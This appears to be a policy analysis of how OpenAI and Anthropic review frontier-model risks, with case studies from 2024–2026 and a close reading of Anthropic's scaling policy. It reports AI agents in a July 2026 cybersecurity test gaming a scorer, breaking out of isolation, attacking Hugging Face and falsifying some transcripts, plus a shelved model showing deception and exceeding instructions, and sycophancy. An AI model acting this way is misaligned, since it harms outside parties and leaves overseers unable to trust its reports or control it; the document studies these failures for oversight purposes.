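The SAG depends on other staff for its reports, and the leadership of that work has changed often. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team in July 2024. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that by the following spring he had left the post to become, in his own description, an "intern" on a healthcare team. The public learned of the move about three weeks after it happened. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the team, and by August he had moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

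The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff now handle these subjects separately, so the dispute is largely about whether to call them a team.

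Constantin originally concluded that no single team had the whole picture any more. If so, the pathways most at risk of neglect are those that cross categories. OpenAI warns of one in its 2025 framework, in which a model good at both hacking and long unsupervised tasks bypasses the company's safeguards and makes every other risk harder to track. A cybersecurity lead might leave part of this pathway to somebody else. Jain and the SAG are the obvious people to catch it, so the group's membership matters more than before.

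Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, have also left. Within three months of publishing the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had therefore lost one of the officials the framework names as able to propose changes, and had given another, the head of preparedness, a different focus.

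The SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but it doesn't have to. In December 2025, OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the council would start with cybersecurity and later cover other dangerous capabilities. Its members would advise on where useful capability ends and potential misuse begins, and OpenAI would use the advice in its evaluations and safeguards. The council could bring in people who don't share the staff's blind spots. However, the Frontier Governance Framework, published five months later, doesn't mention the council, so it gives the council no right to see a threat model.

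### Should the SAG have a veto?

There is a reasonable case for keeping the SAG as an adviser. If new evidence suggests that a model is dangerous, the company may have to act within hours, and the framework has a fast track for such emergencies. A committee with a veto could also block a release by failing to reach a conclusion. Finally, a single decision-maker can't blame the committee for the decision afterwards.

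Giving the SAG a veto over releases need not slow the response to most emergencies, because the urgent step is usually to stop something, and leadership could keep the power to stop a release on its own. If the SAG had to answer within, say, ten days, it could refuse a release but couldn't stall it. OpenAI's training guidelines also suggest that the company considers vetoes workable, since it has proposed giving one to each of several executives for training runs that are very expensive to delay.

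A veto would still have limits, because the chief executive chooses the SAG's members and could replace an uncooperative one at the end of their one-year term. That would be harder if the board appointed the members, or at least had to be consulted, as OpenAI required in 2023.

The better argument for a single decision-maker is accountability, but it holds only if the people above the chief executive know when he has overruled his advisers. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but need not say whether the SAG agreed. OpenAI could require leadership to notify the Safety and Security Committee whenever it rejects a recommendation or acts without one, and to attach the SAG's own account of the disagreement. The chief executive would still make the final decision, and the notice would take an hour or two to write.

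## How OpenAI's internal review worked in known cases, 2024–2026

Six OpenAI decisions between May 2024 and September 2026 show how its review works in practice. The published accounts give at most the SAG's conclusion, never the discussion behind it. They give more detail about other people who raised concerns, such as hands-on testers and outside experts.

| Case | Danger at issue | What OpenAI did | Published role of the SAG |
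|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Misuse, including persuasion | Released it after about a week of formal risk tests | Recommended a "borderline medium" rating for persuasion |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None defined in advance; the model flattered users | Released it, then withdrew it within days | None |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A novice making a biological weapon | Released it with the safeguards for a High model | Its reasoning is not public |
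| gpt-oss, August 2025 | An attacker retraining the model | Released it after building and testing a hostile version | Concluded that the hostile version was below High |
| Cybersecurity test, July 2026 | Agents escaping the test | Ran the test, then paused some training after the escape | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding instructions | Shelved it | None |

### GPT-4o: a week of tests before a fixed date

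GPT-4o was the first major model that OpenAI launched under its December 2023 framework, which allowed a release only if the model rated medium or lower. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that staff felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date and finished them in about a week. One person told the paper the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team said a week had been enough but conceded that this was not the best way to do it. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff.

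OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes a much longer effort, in which more than 100 outside red teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders can attack early versions of a model for months, but the risk ratings have to come from a nearly finished one. The tests that matter most for the release therefore tend to happen last, when a bad result means missing the launch date.

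OpenAI published the ratings in a system card in August, about three months after the launch. The SAG had recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for everything else. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the project, that a later analysis had found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If they meant the medium limit, the framework should have blocked the release. The system card suggests GPT-4o did not exceed that limit, but outsiders can't see the analysis that would settle the question. It is also unclear whether the complaints about the schedule ever reached the SAG.

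### The update that testers found slightly off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. Its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes how the company overrode its own testers.

OpenAI has experts try each new model by hand before launch. Some of them said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against these results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

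The user trial was poor evidence against the testers' concerns because people tend to like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had used users' approval both as part of the training and as evidence that the training had worked, so a larger trial would have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

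OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try updates early. These changes give a tester with a vague worry a better chance of stopping a release. The same protection would help people who review threat models, because a reviewer who suspects that a pathway is missing will rarely have a metric for it.

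Sycophancy was outside the framework's Tracked Categories, so the SAG had no obvious role. The post-mortem attributes the decision to "we" without identifying who made it.

### ChatGPT agent: a High rating without proof

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer to complete tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and switched on the safeguards that rating requires. The company called this precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

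The threat model was the usual one, a novice who needs help making a known agent, but the burden of proof changed. A strict reading of the threshold would have required showing that the model gave novices meaningful help, which can take a long trial. OpenAI instead acted on the possibility that it would. This makes sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. If there is a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold, safeguards are worth having as long as the harm they would prevent in that case is more than ten times their cost.

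By December 2025 OpenAI was applying this approach more generally. Coulton reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. This policy reduces the damage from an inconclusive test, but it doesn't correct a threat model based on the wrong attacker.

OpenAI's announcement presents the rating as the company's decision. It doesn't include whether the SAG proposed the precaution or whether anyone argued that the evidence was too weak to justify it.

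### gpt-oss: building the attacker's version first

Three weeks later, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download and modify. For ChatGPT agent, a precautionary High rating had meant adding safeguards. OpenAI can't enforce safeguards on a model that runs on other people's computers, so the same rating would probably have meant not releasing gpt-oss at all.

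Altman had already postponed the release at least twice. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Samaa TV. He didn't say whether the SAG had asked for the delay.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the threat model in unusual detail. The assumed attacker has technical skill, strong training infrastructure, a large computing budget and the ability to collect data on harmful subjects. Assuming this kind of attacker is better than assuming a lone novice, because one skilled group could retrain the model and pass it to many people who lack those skills.

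OpenAI then did what it expected such an attacker to do. It first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. To make a biology version as capable as possible, it trained the model to browse the web and gave it expert data relevant to biological risk. It trained a cybersecurity version on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI trained both versions with its own training system, which is probably better than most attackers could obtain.

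The results depended on the kind of question.

| Test | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | All models scored higher |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 63% for a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for expert consensus | All models beat the first figure, none the second |
| ProtocolQA: 108 open-ended questions about faulty published procedures | 42% for the median of 19 PhD scientists | All models scored lower |
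| TroubleshootingBench: three questions on each of 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile, out of 12 | All models scored lower |
| Five simulated computer networks to attack | None given | No model succeeded, even with hints |

The SAG reviewed this work and concluded that even the hostile versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, the group relied heavily on the two open-ended tests, because the models already outperformed most experts on the multiple-choice questions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the method, reports that the hostile versions performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model the company had already rated below High.

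### What the outside experts changed

OpenAI also asked three outside reviewers to check the method: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received unpublished details of the training data and an early draft of the paper, and had an hour to question the people who wrote it. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

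Several of these changes went beyond wording. OpenAI added training data on fixing laboratory procedures, built a new test whose answers the model could not have seen in training, and tried stronger software for running the model as an agent. It also stated its assumptions about attackers with few resources but postponed estimating their future costs.

It explained its refusal of the three remaining urgent recommendations:

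- **Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, in every evaluation.** OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from repeating everything.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for a High rating.** OpenAI agreed that the test was imperfect but said that removing it would leave a major gap.
- **Estimate how much an open model adds when closed models refuse to answer.** OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions it used, so the comparison would reveal little.

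In the second refusal, OpenAI kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment, even though the models did badly on it. If a model has to do well on every required test to count as High, this made a High rating less likely. It may not have changed the result, since the models also fell short on TroubleshootingBench. As a further reason for refusing, OpenAI said that broader changes to its criteria were "out of scope for this release". This left the outsiders able to improve the measurements, but with little chance of changing what counted as dangerous.

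OpenAI didn't describe the eight less urgent recommendations it declined, but it still published far more about the outsiders' objections than about the SAG's. It published each urgent recommendation it refused along with its reply, but reported the SAG's review in a single sentence with a favourable conclusion.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would make the best openly available models significantly more dangerous in biology, and concluded that it would not. SecureBio found that the hostile version generally performed better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model when SecureBio began its work. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the assessment, and OpenAI's own follow-up found that they were competitive with the hostile version. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depended on two recent releases and on a comparison it made itself. Wallace and colleagues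 are more guarded than the model card, writing that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities".

The comparison was fair in one respect, since OpenAI gave the hostile version extra training and web browsing that the other open models did not get. But the argument becomes risky when every developer uses it. If each new open model is only 5% more capable than the best existing one, ten releases raise the level by 63%, though no single release looks significant. To catch this, a reviewer would need to judge total capability against a fixed threshold, which the SAG's High rating is supposed to provide.

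### The test that escaped in July 2026

In the next case, the danger came from an evaluation OpenAI was running with GPT-5.6 Sol, an unreleased model, and others. The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents had reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full abilities.

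The test was designed on the assumption that each agent was isolated from the others and from outside systems. But all of them could use an internal service for installing software, which was not designed to keep its users apart. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began leaving messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that some of them then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

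METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside account. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

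Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were supposed to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that would prove success. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the text, so they looked for ways to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

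METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. This makes transcripts less reliable for reviewers who use them to learn what a model did.

The investigation was independent within limits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to see more data, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted a whitewash.

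### Had anyone reviewed the isolation?

No public account shows that the SAG or any other internal body examined the assumption about isolation before the test. METR asked what the agents did. Its scope excluded OpenAI's investigation, OpenAI's planned fixes and some earlier incidents during training. OpenAI published its own report the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

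OpenAI's framework may not have required a review. It requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI had not given any model that rating before Astra. The framework also covers some agents that staff use internally, but it isn't clear whether that included a test like this one. A committee that reviews evaluation results before a release would have seen this test only after it had run.

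Yet the 2025 framework covered roughly this danger in its warning about a model that bypasses the company's safeguards. Nobody seems to have applied that warning to the company's own test environment, where agents with strong hacking skills were running with fewer safeguards than usual.

OpenAI has since changed its threat model, which now lists two pathways to severe cyber harm for models as capable as Astra: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI also built a test based on the incident, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planting tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A test like this before July might have alerted reviewers, although it is much easier to know where to plant the targets after an escape.

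In response, OpenAI also paused certain frontier training for two weeks and delayed a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. Separately, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" a Critical rating for Astra and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI took precautions before it had proof of the model's capabilities.

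### The California lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Boone, the state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any resulting profits. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published.

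The most important allegation for internal review is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", a phrase quoted in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The warning in OpenAI's framework gives the state some support, but a general warning doesn't prove that anyone expected this particular failure. Evidence from the weeks before the attack would be more revealing. METR mentions "precursor activity" that OpenAI dated from 26 June, almost two weeks before the main test began. The failure was in escalation if staff noticed this activity at the time, and in monitoring if they found it only afterwards.

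According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta calls the attack one of "80 known incidents". That would support the claim of foreseeability only if many of those incidents happened before July and OpenAI knew about them then. No court has yet tested any of these allegations.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that OpenAI held back

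On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to exceed its instructions without checking back.

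Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its "most aligned model to date". The next version still failed, which is a good argument against approving a variant because its predecessor was approved, as Altman allegedly tried to do with GPT-4 Turbo. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) uses Jain's statement to give a plausible explanation, which is that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful to customers, so a team that judged the model only on completed tasks would have counted part of the problem as an improvement.

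Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or someone he designated. Jain explained it publicly, but the reports don't establish whether she made it, recommended it or announced what others had decided. Beaumont attributes the delay to OpenAI researchers' concerns, and The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) likewise says that researchers raised them during internal testing. Neither reports any argument for releasing the model or describes the SAG's advice.

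The SAG may not have been the main route for these concerns. Deception and exceeding instructions are not Tracked Categories, although they matter to the safeguards for a model rated Critical in cybersecurity. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes a separate OpenAI check, a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also promised on 9 September that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough. OpenAI kept that promise in an early test, with GPT-6.1.

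Caution was easier because a release that went wrong would have been unusually embarrassing. The Hugging Face attack was recent, and Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. It is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped GPT-4o in May 2024, when the company was under less scrutiny and had a deadline to meet.

### The release rules since November 2026

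OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. The post also covers incident response and disclosure.

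The division fixes a weakness in the older rules, which focused on release. The harm in July occurred during research and involved no customers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

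Unlike a committee, an automatic stop can take effect without anyone having to persuade a colleague, but it responds only to conditions that someone has specified. In July, three days passed between the creation of the main message board and the start of the attack on Hugging Face, so even a much slower stop would have been fast enough if anyone had known to use it.

### How much influence does the SAG have?

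The SAG's published conclusions on GPT-4o and gpt-oss were compatible with release. This is weak evidence that the group is lenient, because successful objections may never become public. Suppose the SAG reviews 20 models in a year and objects to six. Staff fix five of them before launch and abandon the sixth without announcing it. The public then sees 19 releases, each with a favourable conclusion from the SAG, and no sign that the group ever objected.

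Something like this could have happened with gpt-oss, where the SAG may have prompted the extra tests that delayed the launch. It could also have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public heard about because the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped it. But the SAG may equally have had little to do with either decision.

The evidence of influence is better for people outside the SAG, because the public can compare their specific complaints with what OpenAI did. Outside experts persuaded OpenAI to change its gpt-oss tests, and OpenAI published enough to show which changes came from them. OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite hands-on testers' concerns, but the update's failure led it to promise that such concerns could block a launch. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 after researchers raised concerns about it.

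OpenAI could show how much influence the SAG has, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing how many releases the group reviewed each year, how often it asked for changes, and how often leadership refused. Otherwise, the California lawsuit may be the best chance of finding out. Musk's case produced sworn testimony about the earlier Deployment Safety Board, and California could ask for the SAG's records from before July 2026, including any warning about the test environment.

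## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, board and trust: who approves what

Under Anthropic's policy, two people approve its threat models: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who carries out the policy. The policy sets up no committee like OpenAI's SAG. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a separate body that elects a majority of the board, mostly hear about the decision later. Anthropic does more than OpenAI to get written objections to the top of the company, but they usually arrive after the decision.

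The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version.

### How a Risk Report gets approved

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its account of its threat models and the evidence on them, every three to six months. The process has four steps:

1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. The company asks staff for "comprehensive internal feedback" on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too.
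3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.
4. They "promptly" send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the LTBT.

Suppose a microbiologist at Anthropic writes that a draft worries only about novices and ignores trained biologists. The draft's authors may change it in response. If they don't, Amodei and the RSO should still see the comment before they approve the report, and the directors and trustees should see it afterwards. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that its leadership will see such an objection. But nobody at Anthropic has to answer the microbiologist, and the company doesn't have to publish the objection. (It did choose to publish one internal critique in 2025, by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team.)

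The bigger weakness is that much of the feedback concerns models people are already using, because a Risk Report covers the models that are public on a given date, up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could be public for about seven months before a full Risk Report covers it. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. But it sets out the four steps only for Risk Reports, and doesn't promise that staff can criticise these shorter analyses.

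### When the board and the trust have to agree

The one exception to approval by two people is when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the LTBT must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Marginal risk analysis is an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

As an invented example, suppose rival models create a 3% chance of a catastrophe, and Anthropic's next model would raise it to 3.1%. Amodei and the RSO might want to go ahead because the increase is small, or because having a safety-minded company at the frontier does some good, but they couldn't do so alone. The report would also have to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic had done to warn the public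 and press for regulation.

A second approval makes sense here, because a company could justify almost anything by arguing that other developers are doing the same. But the exception depends on the kind of argument the company makes, and a serious internal dispute doesn't trigger it. If the report concludes that the risk is low, two signatures are enough, even if half the staff who commented think the risk is 3%. Executives who admit that the risk is high therefore make approval harder for themselves, because two more bodies must agree with them. Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether a marginal-risk argument played a "major role". The RSO makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, and so probably has a large say in whether the exception applies.

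| Decision | Who starts it | Who must approve | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Subject experts | Chief executive and RSO | Board and LTBT, told afterwards |
| Risk Report that leans on comparison with rivals | Subject experts | Board and LTBT as well | Staff, through feedback |
| Change to the policy, including its thresholds | Chief executive and RSO | Board | LTBT, consulted |
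| Choice of external reviewers | Anthropic | LTBT | Board, consulted |
| Extra external review of a Risk Report | LTBT | Nobody | Reviewers approved by the LTBT |

### The officer

The first two people to hold the RSO post were co-founders with senior technical jobs. Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, oversaw the policy during its first year, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. The July 2026 policy refers only to "a designated member of staff".

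Both men therefore helped to lead the work whose risks they had to judge, and both had a large financial stake in its success. There is still a decent argument for choosing a co-founder, who can refuse the chief executive more safely than a mid-level compliance manager can and is less likely to be misled by a technical summary. But the two people approving a report may share the same blind spots because they built the company together.

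The RSO formally has a veto, because a Risk Report needs both approvals. But Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the two approvers disagree, or who can appoint and dismiss the officer, so it is hard to tell how much power the veto gives the RSO. The RSO also has several duties that many organisations would separate: proposing changes to the policy, interpreting it, approving deployments under it, checking major contracts against it, and receiving reports that somebody has broken it.

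### How the process changed

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, added internal critique and removed the board's role in approving tests in advance. Anthropic had been working with prespecified tests but decided that its best tests changed too often for the directors to approve them this way. Under the new version, staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, and colleagues and outside experts had to have a chance to criticise that argument, including how it interpreted the test results.

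Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite and introduced the Risk Reports. Anthropic had previously promised to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI, a research organisation, judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about such constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice, but that the net effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented the changes. The rewrite also made internal review more important, because outsiders can check whether a company has installed the fixed safeguards it promised, but a promise to make a good argument requires someone willing to challenge that argument.

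Three smaller revisions in 2026 changed who sees what:

- On 2 April, version 3.1 revised how Anthropic uses internal feedback. The current wording is that the company "may" use it to improve the report, so feedback can serve as a record for the approvers even if the authors ignore it.
- On 29 April, version 3.2 let the LTBT request an external review, gave it approval over the choice of reviewers, and required the company to brief it regularly.
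- On 8 July, version 3.4 ended the promise to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now get the full text, and the rest get one with minimal redactions.

Anthropic called the April edits mostly clarifications. Its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026), describes two of them in detail, one on the threshold for automated research and one on the company's freedom to pause. The feedback edit appears only in the changelog at the back of the policy. It may well be as minor as Anthropic suggests, but the public log should have included it because it concerns how the company treats its internal critics.

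Anthropic made the July change because some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. That is reasonable, since a full account of how to steal or misuse a model is dangerous. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, so 200 could be a small minority. That is still a lot of readers, but their independence matters more than their number. Anthropic doesn't say how it picks them, and it guarantees them only the final report, after Amodei and the RSO have approved it.

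### Redrawing the attacker: the insider exclusion

Staff can criticise the threat models in a Risk Report, but some of the most important assumptions are in the policy itself, and the staff feedback step doesn't apply to policy changes. The chief executive and RSO propose those changes, the board approves them, and the LTBT only has to be consulted.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic edited a footnote, reducing the range of attackers its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security had to stop. ASL-3 is a set of protections for models that might help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. Its security measures guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic had already exempted ASL-3 security from stopping "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", which roughly means skilled employees working for a foreign government. The edit extended the exemption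 to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched with ASL-3 protections.

The footnote mattered because Anthropic committed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and a narrower definition of the attacker made it easier for safeguards to count as adequate.

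Anthropic gave a reason for each threat model. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little risk. For automated AI research, it worried that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

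The second argument is fine, but the first is less convincing, because a single thief could give everyone access by publishing the weights. A company can also fix a jailbreak, but it can't recall a leaked model. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 20% chance of a jailbreak that takes a month to fix, and a 1% chance that an insider leaks the weights permanently. Over five years, jailbreaks would leave the model exposed for an average of one month, and leaks for about a month and a half, even though leaks are 20 times less likely. Anthropic could reply that an insider would be more likely to sell a model quietly than publish it, or that 1% is far too high. An internal critic might have had something useful to add on both points, but the published explanation doesn't mention any disagreement.

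Changing a rule shortly before a launch looks bad because the company by then knows roughly what the model can do and how good its security is, so it can fit the rule to the model. The edit would have made a practical difference only if Anthropic doubted that it could stop such insiders. But people also tend to find mistakes in a rule when they are about to apply it for the first time, because they read it more closely. Public information doesn't show whether Anthropic was fitting the rule to the model or correcting a mistake. Anthropic could have avoided most of the suspicion by judging Opus 4 under the old footnote, or by publishing a list of the security measures that fell short of the old footnote. The current policy still lets the company publish a change on the day it takes effect.

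The policy has since begun to cover insider threats again, but for more powerful models. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry protect against malicious employees with the highest level of access. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) welcomed the fact that this includes a company's own chief executive. Anthropic's own plan includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. For weapons that novices could make, Anthropic still recommends only precautions against "opportunistic" theft.

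### Redrawing the weapon: the May 2026 threshold

In the other edit, made in version 3.3 on 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic gives no further reason in the changelog, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change.

Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for the expertise whose scarcity now prevents people from developing such weapons. The policy describes a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model must let that team design and use a new weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The weapon must also be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. When Anthropic introduced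 a threshold for advanced weapons programmes in March 2025, it covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs".

The new test identifies the obstacle that a model would have to remove, which gives evaluators something definite to measure, and it covers private groups as well as states. But it may miss a model that helps a team that already has its specialist. If the model lets that person finish two years of work in two months, it has made the attack much easier, yet it might not cross the threshold because it hasn't replaced a recruit. The novice trials overlooked experts in the same way, at a lower level of skill.

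Anthropic's experts may have considered this case and had a good answer. But an argument over it could have ended when the board approved the new wording, without the written feedback that a Risk Report would have required. Anthropic could easily extend the feedback step to threshold changes and send the comments to the directors before they vote.

### Reporting a breach

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken its policy can report it, anonymously or by name. The employee can choose among several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record, correct substantiated problems and protect the employee from retaliation. In early 2026, it added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might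 be a violation.

The board gets a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, including those the company couldn't substantiate. OpenAI's published framework doesn't guarantee this. If a substantiated breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. The policy doesn't guarantee that the LTBT will receive these updates.

Anthropic also limits non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company. It won't impose one on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns, and anyone who signs one may reveal that it exists. These limits protect criticism but don't make clear how much confidential detail a critic may disclose, and a warning about a threat model is easy to dismiss without detail.

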